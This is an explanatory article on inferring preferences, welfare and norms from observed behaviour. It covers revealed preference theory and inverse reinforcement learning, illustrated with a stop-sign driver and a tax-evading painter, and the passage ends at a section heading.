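# Inferring values and obligations from observed behaviour when the agent may act wrongly

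## Terms and assumptions behind reading values from behaviour

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what an agent wants, or which rules bind it, from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, a household, a company, an animal or a machine. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s as revealed preference, and machine-learning researchers since about 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Courts face a similar problem when they infer unwritten law from the conduct of the people or states it binds. The record holds only actions, so the observer always has to assume some link between what an agent values and what it does. That link is hard to specify because agents make mistakes and break rules they know to be binding.

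### A driver at a stop sign

Suppose a driver in California slows to about five miles an hour at a stop sign and rolls through the intersection, although the state's vehicle code requires her to stop at the limit line. She may not have seen the sign, or she may have been in a hurry. She may believe that the rule does not apply to her, because the road is empty or because she thinks slowing to a crawl counts as stopping. Or she may have broken the rule knowing that it applied. Some of these explanations can be true together, but they have different implications. An observer who knew she was in a hurry would have some reason to think she values her time highly, but would learn nothing about her values if she had simply missed the sign.

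Johannes Feest's *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968) separates conformity, which an observer can see, from compliance, which also requires that the driver knows the rule and intends to follow it. Feest spent several days in early 1967 in a parked car near three stop signs, recording how drivers crossed. With cross traffic present, 78% of 72 drivers came to a full stop, compared with 15% of 169 when there was none. Most of the drivers who stopped for cross traffic would probably not have stopped for the sign alone, so conformity can be much more common than compliance. In his complete count of 391 drivers who met no cross traffic, 62% made a rolling stop, which police guidance put at 2 to 10 miles an hour, and only 4% did not slow down.

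Feest had less success in finding out why drivers rolled instead of stopping. He identified just one who seemed to have overlooked the sign. That driver came in fast, nearly hit another car, checked twice, and then went on slowly. Some of the others may have thought they had stopped fully, or interpreted the rule more loosely. Feest thought most drivers found the strict rule unreasonable, since they often had to pass the line to see into the cross street. Enforcement was also lax, with stop signs accounting for 617 of the 22,158 citations for moving violations in Berkeley in 1966. The study was small, and Feest doubted that its percentages held even for the rest of Berkeley, but his difficulty in telling one motive from another does not depend on them.

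### The decision model

Much of the formal work describes an agent like this driver with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who chooses repeatedly while the world changes partly at random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, build it from these parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in. For the driver, a state might record her speed, her distance from the line, and whether another car or a police officer is in view.
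- The actions are what she can do in a state: brake to a halt, slow to a crawl, or drive on.
- The transition probabilities, T(s′|s,a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. If she rolls past a hedge that hides the cross street, there is a small chance that the next state is a collision.
- The reward function, r(s,a), gives a score to each action in each state and stands for what she wants. It might subtract a little for every second of delay, something for a fine and a great deal for a crash.
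- The discount factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only as far as the state records it.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. (Economists more often use the word for taxes and regulations.) "Roll through when the road looks clear, otherwise stop" is a policy. Its value from a starting state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

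V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and an optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for a good policy by trial and error. That works well for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1.

No part of the model represents the vehicle code itself. A law can affect the transitions, if breaking it sometimes leads to a fine, or the reward function, if the driver dislikes breaking the law. A driver who has no such dislike and expects no fine may follow the same policy with or without the law, even though the law still binds her.

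In a model of this kind, the optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, but a real driver may stop one morning and roll through the next. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians usually explain the difference by assuming that the observer sees only part of the state. For example, the observer may not know that the driver is late. A record of speeds would also omit passengers, who seem to have mattered in Berkeley, where Feest found that 21% of accompanied drivers came to a full stop, compared with 10% of those driving alone. Many machine-learning researchers attribute the inconsistency to the agent instead. They assume that she picks better options more often, but not always, and call this assumption Boltzmann rationality.

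An agent's decision-making process turns its reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner. They write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases. A perfect planner would return the optimal policy for any reward function. A human planner can fall short of this because people forget things, misjudge odds and give too much weight to the immediate future.

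Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same driving. A woman who values her time highly and judges the danger correctly may roll through a stop sign. A man who cares about safety above all may do the same because he underestimates how often cars emerge from behind a hedge. An observer who assumes that both drivers plan well will mistake the man's misjudgement for indifference to risk.

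### Revealed preference

Economists made a similar assumption long before anyone wrote about planners. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states that a consumer who buys a bundle of goods x reveals that she prefers it to another bundle y if y cost no more than x at the prices she faced. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, along with a test of it called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if one purchase reveals a preference for x over y, no other purchase should reveal a preference for y over x.

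For example, a shopper spends $10 on six loaves of bread at $1 each and two cups of coffee at $2 each. Two loaves and four cups would also have cost $10, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. Coffee then goes up to $3, and she buys two loaves and four cups for $14, although her old basket would have cost only $12. These purchases violate the axiom. If she would always like a little more of something, no fixed ranking of the two baskets can account for both choices. She may have made a mistake, or her tastes may have changed, but the violation does not show which.

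According to Econlib's biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. He also proposed, more radically, to define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely declined to adopt this definition, and the usual view now is that preferences are mental evaluations.

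If preferring something is the same as choosing it, nobody can choose against her own preferences, and the driver who never saw the stop sign preferred rolling through it to stopping, by definition. We can call a choice a mistake only if choices are evidence of preferences, since evidence can mislead. Some economists and philosophers dispute even this weaker assumption.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

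Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the corresponding problem for Markov decision processes. The observer knows the states, the actions and how actions change the state, and must find the reward function from either the agent's whole policy or a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell had in mind teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

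Ng and Russell posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior", so they assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial ones fit equally well. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. As a rule of thumb, they suggested choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms its rivals by as wide a margin as possible.

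Later definitions are looser. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the task as inferring an agent's reward function from "its policy or observed behavior", omitting the word "optimal". This definition covers fallible agents but requires a further assumption about how they fail.

The economic and machine-learning versions are closely related. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory similar in spirit to IRL, and Rawat and Rust show that econometric models of repeated choice lead to much the same equations as IRL. Classic consumer theory deals with purchases under a budget, and IRL with sequences of actions whose consequences arrive later.

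### Errors and violations

Psychologists who study road accidents have long distinguished errors from violations. An error is the failure of a planned action to achieve its intended consequences, a definition that *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* repeats from earlier work. A violation is a deliberate departure from the practices that people believe necessary for safety. The distinction has some statistical support from *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015), which pooled studies that used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, a survey in which drivers report their own lapses and offences. Drivers who reported more violations tended to have higher recorded speeds (a correlation of 0.24 over 20 samples), but those who reported more errors did not (−0.08 over 16 samples). It is less certain that two separate psychological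 mechanisms lie behind the answers. The researchers who drew the distinction in 1990 offered this as a hypothesis, and *Network models of driver behavior* criticises later writers for citing it as proved.

Inference from behaviour requires definitions that do not depend on intent, because intent is one of the things the observer is trying to infer. An error is an action that serves the agent's aims poorly, as measured by its reward function, because of bias, false belief or limited thought. A violation is an action that breaks a norm applying to the agent, where a norm is a rule in force in some group. An action can be a violation even if it serves the agent's aims or the agent does not care about the norm.

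*Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives the example of a driver who misreads the signs and takes the wrong exit from a roundabout. This driver has made an error but broken no rule. A driver who knows the law, sees that the cross street is clear and no police are about, and rolls through a stop sign to save a few seconds has committed a violation, which may be rational given what she wants. Feest's driver, who apparently overlooked the sign, both broke the law and made an error, since he nearly had a crash that he presumably wanted to avoid.

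Police records don't separate deliberate traffic offences from unintentional ones. Recorded speeding falls steeply with age, but recorded sign and signal offences stay roughly level after 30. De Winter and colleagues think it likely that older drivers often commit sign and signal offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and their ability to divide attention have declined.

A driver who thinks the rule does not apply is harder to classify. If she wants to obey the law but wrongly believes that slowing to a crawl is enough, her rolling stop breaks the statute and defeats her own aim. But Feest raised the possibility that the "living law" of Berkeley permitted rolling stops. If it did, she broke the written rule but followed the one her neighbours enforced on each other, so an observer has to specify which standard he means before he can count violations. Ignoring errors will lead him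 to credit people with aims they do not have, and if he ignores violations, he may conclude from Feest's 62% that California law allows rolling stops.

### Uses of the inference

Copying the agent's policy is enough to predict its behaviour under familiar conditions, but a reward function becomes useful when conditions change. Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, lower taxes on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon emissions. The welfare result depends on knowing consumers' real preferences, so any uncorrected error in their choices would carry over into it. Google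 Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Builders of machines can sometimes manage without the true reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovered that function. This doesn't help when the expert breaks rules that the machine should follow. A car that learned to cross intersections from Feest's drivers would mostly roll through them. Tesla deliberately included a "rolling stop" function in its driving software, which let cars pass all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour, according to its *Important Safety Recall*. In 2022 the company recalled up to 53,822 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the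 US road-safety regulator, and told owners that a software update would disable the function.

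## Deciding which value is to be inferred

Before choosing a method, an observer has to decide what he is trying to learn. A record of someone's behaviour can be evidence of what she will do next, what she wants, what is good for her, what she thinks she should do, or what her neighbours or the law require of her. These can all differ, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

### Seven possible targets

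Consider a house painter who does some of his jobs for cash. Last year he earned $60,000, but he left $12,000 in cash off his tax return, which saved him about $3,600. He thinks tax evasion is wrong and has told his children so. Someone studying his conduct could be trying to find out any of these things:

- His disposition to choose is what he would do in each of a range of circumstances. He leaves out cash but reports every cheque, and he would probably report the cash too if his clients had to file a record of it.
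- His preference is how he ranks the outcomes. He may rank an extra $3,600 and a small risk of a fine above a clean record. If he wrongly believes that cash from private households is exempt, though, his return shows very little about how he ranks money against honesty.
- His welfare is how well his life goes for him. The money helps, but if he dreads every letter from the tax office he may be worse off overall than if he had paid.
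- His considered judgement is what he thinks he should do when he reflects on it, which is to declare everything.
- The norm in force among local painters may be to keep cash jobs off the books. A shared habit of evasion would not establish this, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, but it would be good evidence if painters ridiculed colleagues who declared their cash.
- The law requires him to declare the cash, whatever other painters do.
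- What is in fact right could differ from all of these. If his taxes paid for the persecution of a minority, evasion might be right even though the law, his neighbours and his own conscience condemned it.

A tax office that wants to forecast next year's revenue needs to know only the painter's disposition, but an economist asking whether a lower tax rate would benefit the painter needs to know his preferences or his welfare. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen complained that economists expected one preference ordering to represent all four.

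*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises machine-learning researchers on similar grounds, because many of them assume that a reward function can both represent a person's values and specify what a machine should do for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant that learned to prepare the painter's tax return from his earlier returns would leave out the cash, while one that followed the standards for a tax preparer would ask about it.

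### Choosing against one's preferences

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice would merge the painter's preference with his disposition. Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people's choices do not depend only on their own preferences. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither is selfish than if both are.

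Suppose two neighbours depend on a road that their taxes maintain. Each gives 4 to evading tax while the other pays, 3 to both paying, 2 to both evading, and 1 to paying while the other evades. If both follow their preferences, they evade and get 2 each. If both instead follow a moral code that tells them to pay, they get 3 each. An observer who then inferred their preferences from their tax returns would wrongly conclude that each prefers paying to evading when the other pays.

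In *Rational Fools*, Sen explained how this could happen. His argument depends on separating narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) point out in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. A painter who declares his cash income because underfunded schools upset him acts from sympathy, and paying the tax makes him feel better. If he expects paying to leave him worse off but does it because he thinks evasion is wrong, he acts from commitment.

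Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is angry when the second takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, when that is the one he got. The first boy's anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have given it up only out of politeness. If he had chosen first and taken the small apple, an economist watching him would have had no sign of this.

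The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that choosing and preferring are different, but disagrees that people choose against their preferences out of duty. Hausman (2005) argued in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that economists should keep a single notion of preference and study the many things that shape it. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defines a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives as she understands them, which includes every influence on her choice except her beliefs and constraints. Duty affects this ranking, as pleasure does, so a painter who pays out of duty prefers to pay.

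This dispute is partly about words, but it affects what an observer can find. On Hausman's definition, a well-informed person's choice shows how she ranks her options, but not how much of the ranking comes from duty and how much from self-interest. It also does not show that she expects to benefit. Hausman's example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her interests.

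### False beliefs and missing options

Hausman's main argument against defining preference by choice is that people act on what they believe. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. Their choices look the same, so an observer must know what each man believed to infer what either prefers. The observer usually cannot learn this from their conduct without making assumptions about what they want.

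A second difficulty is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Each of the neighbours decides only whether to pay his own taxes. Neither can choose "both pay" or "he pays while I evade", yet how they rank these outcomes explains what they do. If preferences were only choices, Hausman argues, nobody could assign scores to the outcomes of a game like this. Similarly, voters choose only how to cast their own vote but care about who wins.

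### Weakness of will

The painter may know the law, decide on reflection that he should declare the cash, and still leave it out. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Donald Davidson asked how people can act this way. He found two principles persuasive. The first is that a person who judges one act better than another also wants to do it more. The second is that if he wants to do one act more than another, and believes he is free to do either, he will do the one he wants more if he intentionally does either. Together these seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what he judges to be worse, but Davidson thought that people plainly do.

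He solved this by distinguishing two judgements. The painter judges that, all things considered, it would be better to declare the cash. This judgement is about what his reasons support, much as a forecaster judges that the evidence supports rain. The painter also judges outright that leaving the cash out is better, and acts on that. The two judgements are consistent, just as the evidence can support rain on a day that stays dry. But the painter is irrational, because he does not act on the judgement that takes all his reasons into account.

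Davidson therefore keeps a close link between what people want and what they intentionally do. If Davidson is right, the painter's return is good evidence of what the painter most wanted when he filed it, but poor evidence of his considered judgement. Some philosophers doubt that it is good evidence even of what he most wanted, because they think people can also act against an outright judgement.

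Weakness of will does not always mean giving in to temptation, and it would be a mistake to correct for it as if it did. In Davidson's example, a man has gone to bed without brushing his teeth. He weighs everything up and concludes that he would do better to stay in bed, but his feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he wearily gets up. An observer would probably credit him with self-control, even though he acted against his own judgment.

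### Revealed preference as a tool

Some economists reply that they never meant to describe anyone's mind. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economics and psychology address different questions, so psychological findings cannot refute economic models. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) agreed that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but he thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

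Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes several positions called "revealed preference". Some economists use the term for mathematical tools that fit a utility function, a numerical score for options, to recorded choices and then predict new ones. Others claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use, or that preferences are just patterns of choice. Beck argues against the last claim, but someone who rejects it can still use the tools.

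These tools can also lead to wrong predictions in situations the observer hasn't seen. Beck discusses a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. An economist who saw her only on ordinary mornings could give coffee a higher score than tea. The scores would fit every choice he had recorded, but he would predict the wrong drink before an important meeting.

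*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Johanna Thoma, 2020) tries to save the behavioural definition from the problem of false beliefs by allowing beliefs into the description of a person's options but not into the definition of preference. Tony would then count as choosing from a list that did not include Pizza Vesuvio. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent would no longer be making the same choice, and that nobody could tell what either had chosen just by watching him. Beck adds that people have countless beliefs about their options, and Thoma includes only those that would change what they chose. To Beck, this amounts to asking which features the person cares about, so it relies on preferences without calling them that.

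Explanation is also a problem, because if preferring to evade just means evading, the painter's preference cannot cause him to evade. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a good explanation can bring many choices under one pattern without naming a cause. Beck replies that economists often do mean preferences as causes. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner argues instead that economists can manage without an explicit definition of preference.

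For a revenue forecast, the defenders seem to be right as long as circumstances stay much the same, since a pattern in past returns may be enough, whatever its cause. But if the tax office announces that it will audit more painters, the announcement changes what painters believe about the risk of being caught. A forecaster then needs to know whether they had been evading tax because they thought they were safe or because they thought cash was exempt.

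### Moral choices as preferences

In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to Tyler Cowen, who had written that what people want is not enough to define the good. Hanson argues that people also make moral choices, and that if those choices meet some simple consistency conditions, they formally imply a set of preferences. He thinks these preferences exactly describe our concepts of justice and the good. Where moral choices are inconsistent, he treats them as consistent preferences plus avoidable error. This lets economists apply familiar tools to moral disagreement, for example by looking for bargains that give each side more of what it morally wants.

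Hanson is right that an economist can represent consistent moral choices as preferences. Deciding which choices to represent is harder. Suppose the painter votes for stricter tax enforcement at every election and evades his own taxes every spring. His votes may reveal his moral preferences, and his tax returns may show a recurring error. The reverse may also be true, or he may want everyone else to pay. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

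The consistency conditions also need interpreting. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He described a dinner guest who would take an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing when only one is left. She looks inconsistent until we learn that she thinks it rude to take the last one. Even if an observer can work out a person's whole concept of the good, that person may be mistaken about what is good.

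### Choosing which choices count

Policymakers often want to know what would make someone better off even when his choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a criterion for such cases. They describe each decision by the options available and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but should not affect a planner's evaluation of it. Examples include the time of the decision and which option is the default. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if, roughly, he never chooses y when x is available.

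Suppose the painter can declare all of his cash, half of it or none. In some years he gives his accountant binding instructions in January. He then ranks all above half and half above none. In other years he decides at the April deadline, with the bill in front of him, and ranks half first, none second and all last. If he always picks the highest-ranked option available, the criterion gives these results:

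| Comparison | January choice | April choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or none | Half | Half | Half is better for him |
| All or half | All | Half | No ranking |
| All or none | All | None | No ranking |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, rankings of this kind never contain cycles. They accept gaps in the rankings to avoid ever overruling a person's choices.

A planner who wants a fuller ranking can restrict the criterion to choices made under conditions he considers sound. Bernheim and Rangel call the remaining choices the "welfare-relevant domain". Declaring everything ranks as best for the painter if the planner discards the April choices, and as worst if he discards the January ones. He might trust the January choices because the painter was calm, or the April choices because the painter could feel what the tax would cost him. Bernheim and Rangel write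 that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", so the planner has to make a value judgement. They suggest he might leave out decisions in which someone confused or manipulated the chooser, but he would need a standard for what counts as manipulation.

The planner also needs judgement to separate an option from its setting. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if the planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. They treat the time of choice as part of the setting, because "chosen by the painter in April" would no longer be true if someone else chose. They accept that other analysts may separate the two differently.

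The criterion rests on a further value judgement, that choices deserve respect because they are choices. Bernheim and Rangel do not claim that choices reveal a deeper objective. If the painter evaded in both January and April, they would rank evasion as better for him even if he lost sleep over it for years. Someone who thinks welfare consists in how a life feels would reject that ranking. The criterion also covers only the chooser's own welfare, so it leaves out the people who depend on his taxes.

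### The is-ought objection

David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality tend to slip from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson raise this problem for machines that learn ethics from people. Observation gives a machine premises about what people do or believe. However many it has, they do not entail that anything is right, so the machine needs at least one ethical premise from somewhere else. It could not conclude that painters may evade tax just from observing that most of them do, or that evasion is wrong just from observing that nearly everyone condemns it.

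This is a good objection to inferring what is right from conduct alone, but it does not apply to most of the other targets. It is a fact about the painter that he does not declare cash, wants the money, or thinks evasion wrong. Whether local painters enforce a norm against declaring cash is also a matter of fact, even if the norm is a bad one. An observer can be wrong about any of these, but stating them does not derive an "ought" from an "is". The observer would do that if he concluded, without another premise, that the painter should do as he wants or as his colleagues expect.

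Welfare and law are less clear cases. An observer who studies welfare has to decide whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in something else, and he cannot settle this by observing conduct. Once he has decided, he can look for the facts. Many legal philosophers think the content of the law is a matter of social fact. Others, notably Ronald Dworkin, have held that working out what the law requires takes some moral judgement. If they are right, the objection also applies to part of the law.

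People's moral judgements could be evidence of what is right even if they don't entail it, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence of what is wrong with a patient. But the claim that the painter's conscience is reliable is itself a premise that needs support. We can check doctors' opinions against what happens to their patients, whereas we have no agreed list of moral answers to check the painter's conscience against.

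Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose to take ethical principles from moral philosophy and use observation to find out how they apply. One of their principles requires a person's reasons for an act to be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. The painter might say he evades tax because it saves him money and public services carry on regardless. Data on taxpayers' behaviour would help economists determine whether services would carry on if everyone with those reasons evaded tax. The data would not show that the principle is correct, and many utilitarians would reject it.

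### Evidence for each target

| Target | Evidence that bears on it | What would count as getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to choose | Repeated choices in varied circumstances | The person acts differently from the prediction in circumstances it was meant to cover |
| Preference | Choices, together with evidence of what the person believed and which options she thought she had | Treating a choice that rested on a false belief as a sign of what she wants |
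| Welfare | Health, feelings, satisfaction with life or selected choices, depending on the theory of welfare | Calling an outcome better for her when, on the chosen theory, it makes her life go worse |
| Considered judgement | What she says after reflection, including in surveys and ratings, and the advice she gives others | Taking a lapse, or an answer given to please the questioner, for her settled view |
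| Norm in force in a group | What members expect of each other, and how they react when someone deviates | Mistaking a common habit for a rule, or missing a rule that people often break |
| Law | Statutes, court decisions and, for unwritten law, practice that people accept as binding | Stating a rule that the legal system does not contain, or missing one that it does |
| What is in fact right | Moral argument, with facts about consequences and perhaps people's considered judgements | Approving a wrong act because it is common, popular or legal |

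## Inferring a reward function by assuming nearly optimal choice

In inverse reinforcement learning the observer usually assumes that the agent does nearly as well as she could by her own reward function. He then works in three steps:

1. He fixes the decision problem, which means the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and usually the discount factor. This leaves only the reward function unknown.
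2. He assumes a behavioural model, a function f that takes a reward function R and returns a policy f(R). It is his guess at the agent's planner.
3. He searches for reward functions whose policy f(R) agrees with the choices he has recorded.

The third step is usually a loop. A computer guesses a reward function, works out the policy that function would produce, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the guess.

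Suppose a woman has lunch at a canteen that offers cake or salad, and she takes cake at 80 of 100 lunches. Today's choice does not affect tomorrow's, so the observer can ignore transitions and compare just two rewards.

### Strict optimality

When choices have later consequences, the observer needs the total value of an action, including what follows from it. Researchers write this as

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′),

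where V*(s′) is the value of the best policy from the next state s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. Under strict optimality, the agent takes action a in state s only if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b) for every other available action b.

Under this assumption, the woman at the canteen must value both dishes equally, because she took each at least once and so each must be best. The observer would reach the same conclusion even if she had taken 99 cakes and one salad. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers turned to probabilistic models because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and because an observer's list of relevant features always misses something the person cared about.

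### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality allows for worse choices but makes them less likely. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a|s) = exp(η Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(η Q*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number η measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With η = 0 she chooses at random, and as η grows she comes closer to strict optimality. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, because the probability of an action falls exponentially with the value it gives up.

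With two options, the formula reduces to

η × (value of cake − value of salad) = ln(P(cake) / P(salad)).

The woman takes cake 80% of the time, so the right-hand side is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The record determines only this scaled preference, the product on the left, so we can't tell whether she has a strong preference that she follows carelessly or a weak one that she follows carefully.

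### Dynamic discrete choice

Econometricians reached the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987 under the name dynamic discrete choice. In these models the agent always takes the action with the highest total value. Her reward for action a in state s is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a temporary influence that only she can see. For example, she might want salad today because she had a large breakfast.

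If these influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale σ, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). This is the softmax formula again, with 1/σ in place of η. The Q-values differ a little, because the agent knows that she will also have reasons of the moment in future. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

which is higher than the value of its best single action, since it is useful to be able to choose later.

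The two interpretations fit the lunches equally well but have different implications for what would help the woman. Suppose a helper offers to bring her cake every day. Let salad be worth 0 and cake 1.39, with η and σ both equal to 1. If her 20 salads were mistakes, choosing for herself gives her an average of 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 per lunch, and the helper raises this to 1.39. If she had good reasons for the salads, choosing for herself gives her an average of ln(4 + 1), or about 1.61, because she gets whichever dish suits her that day, and the helper lowers this to 1.39.

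### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods

Maximum-entropy IRL starts from a list of features φ(s,a), such as the minutes a driver spends on motorways or the number of turns she makes. The observer adds up each feature over the recorded trips. Many policies would produce the same totals on average, and he picks the most random of them, so that he assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Formally, he maximises

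E[ −Σ βᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ βᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] = the recorded average.

Rawat and Rust show that the solution is the softmax policy of dynamic discrete choice, with a reward function that is a weighted sum of the features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The weights are easy to adjust. If the model's driver spends less time on motorways than the real driver, the computer raises the weight on motorways until the totals agree.

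Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy can lead to different predictions when choices come in sequence. Suppose that three routes to work are equally good. At the first junction a driver can turn left onto one of them, or right towards a second junction where the other two divide. Under Boltzmann rationality with η = 1, left and right are equally valuable, so she takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy with σ = 1, she takes each route a third of the time, because there are two good routes to the right. If she does, an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that she likes the first route less than the other two.

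Both methods can produce a single best estimate. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability to every candidate reward function:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(aₜ|sₜ).

P(R) is how plausible R seemed beforehand, and the product is the probability of the recorded actions if R is true. With a flat prior, if the agent chose cake at 80 of 100 lunches, there is a 95% probability that the scaled preference is within about 0.5 of 1.39. If it chose cake at 8 of 10 lunches, the margin would be about three times as wide.

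Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, criticised the original version for defining the probability of the data in an ad hoc way. In their version, the observer does not need to know η, because he can give it a prior and infer it along with the reward function. For the agents in their experiments who acted suboptimally, the inferred preferences were accurate enough to produce policies that served those agents better than their own behaviour had.

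### Ambiguity when the agent makes no mistakes

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right and the observer knows the agent's whole policy, many reward functions fit that policy. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted behaviour, because every policy gains equally. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change it under strict optimality, and under Boltzmann rationality dividing η by the same number cancels the effect.

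A third change, called potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. The observer can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and replace the reward function with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, a traveller can walk straight from the station to her hotel or stop at a café on the way. Let β = 0.9, and suppose we add 9 to her reward for walking to the café and subtract 10 from her reward for walking from there to the hotel. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the gain. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, or does not care about either.

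Rolland and colleagues restate a theorem about which reward functions are consistent with a given softmax policy. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function gives the states those values and produces the observed policy. In a problem with a thousand states, the policy therefore leaves a thousand numbers undetermined.

The reward function r(s,a) = ln π(a|s), with σ = 1, always fits. It rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it, and Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator. It makes every state worth zero, so the agent has no reason to care where her actions lead. A driver with this reward function would keep taking her usual turn even after it became a dead end.

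This ambiguity matters when conditions change, because a shaped reward function can then lead to different choices than the underlying reward would. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. The robot developed a new crawling gait with a method that tries to separate shaping from the underlying reward. The method is guaranteed to separate them only if the environment is deterministic and rewards depend on the state alone.

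Economists often deal with the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of readers of serialised fiction, for instance, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit every recorded choice perfectly but make wrong predictions about new conditions.

### Observing several environments or experts

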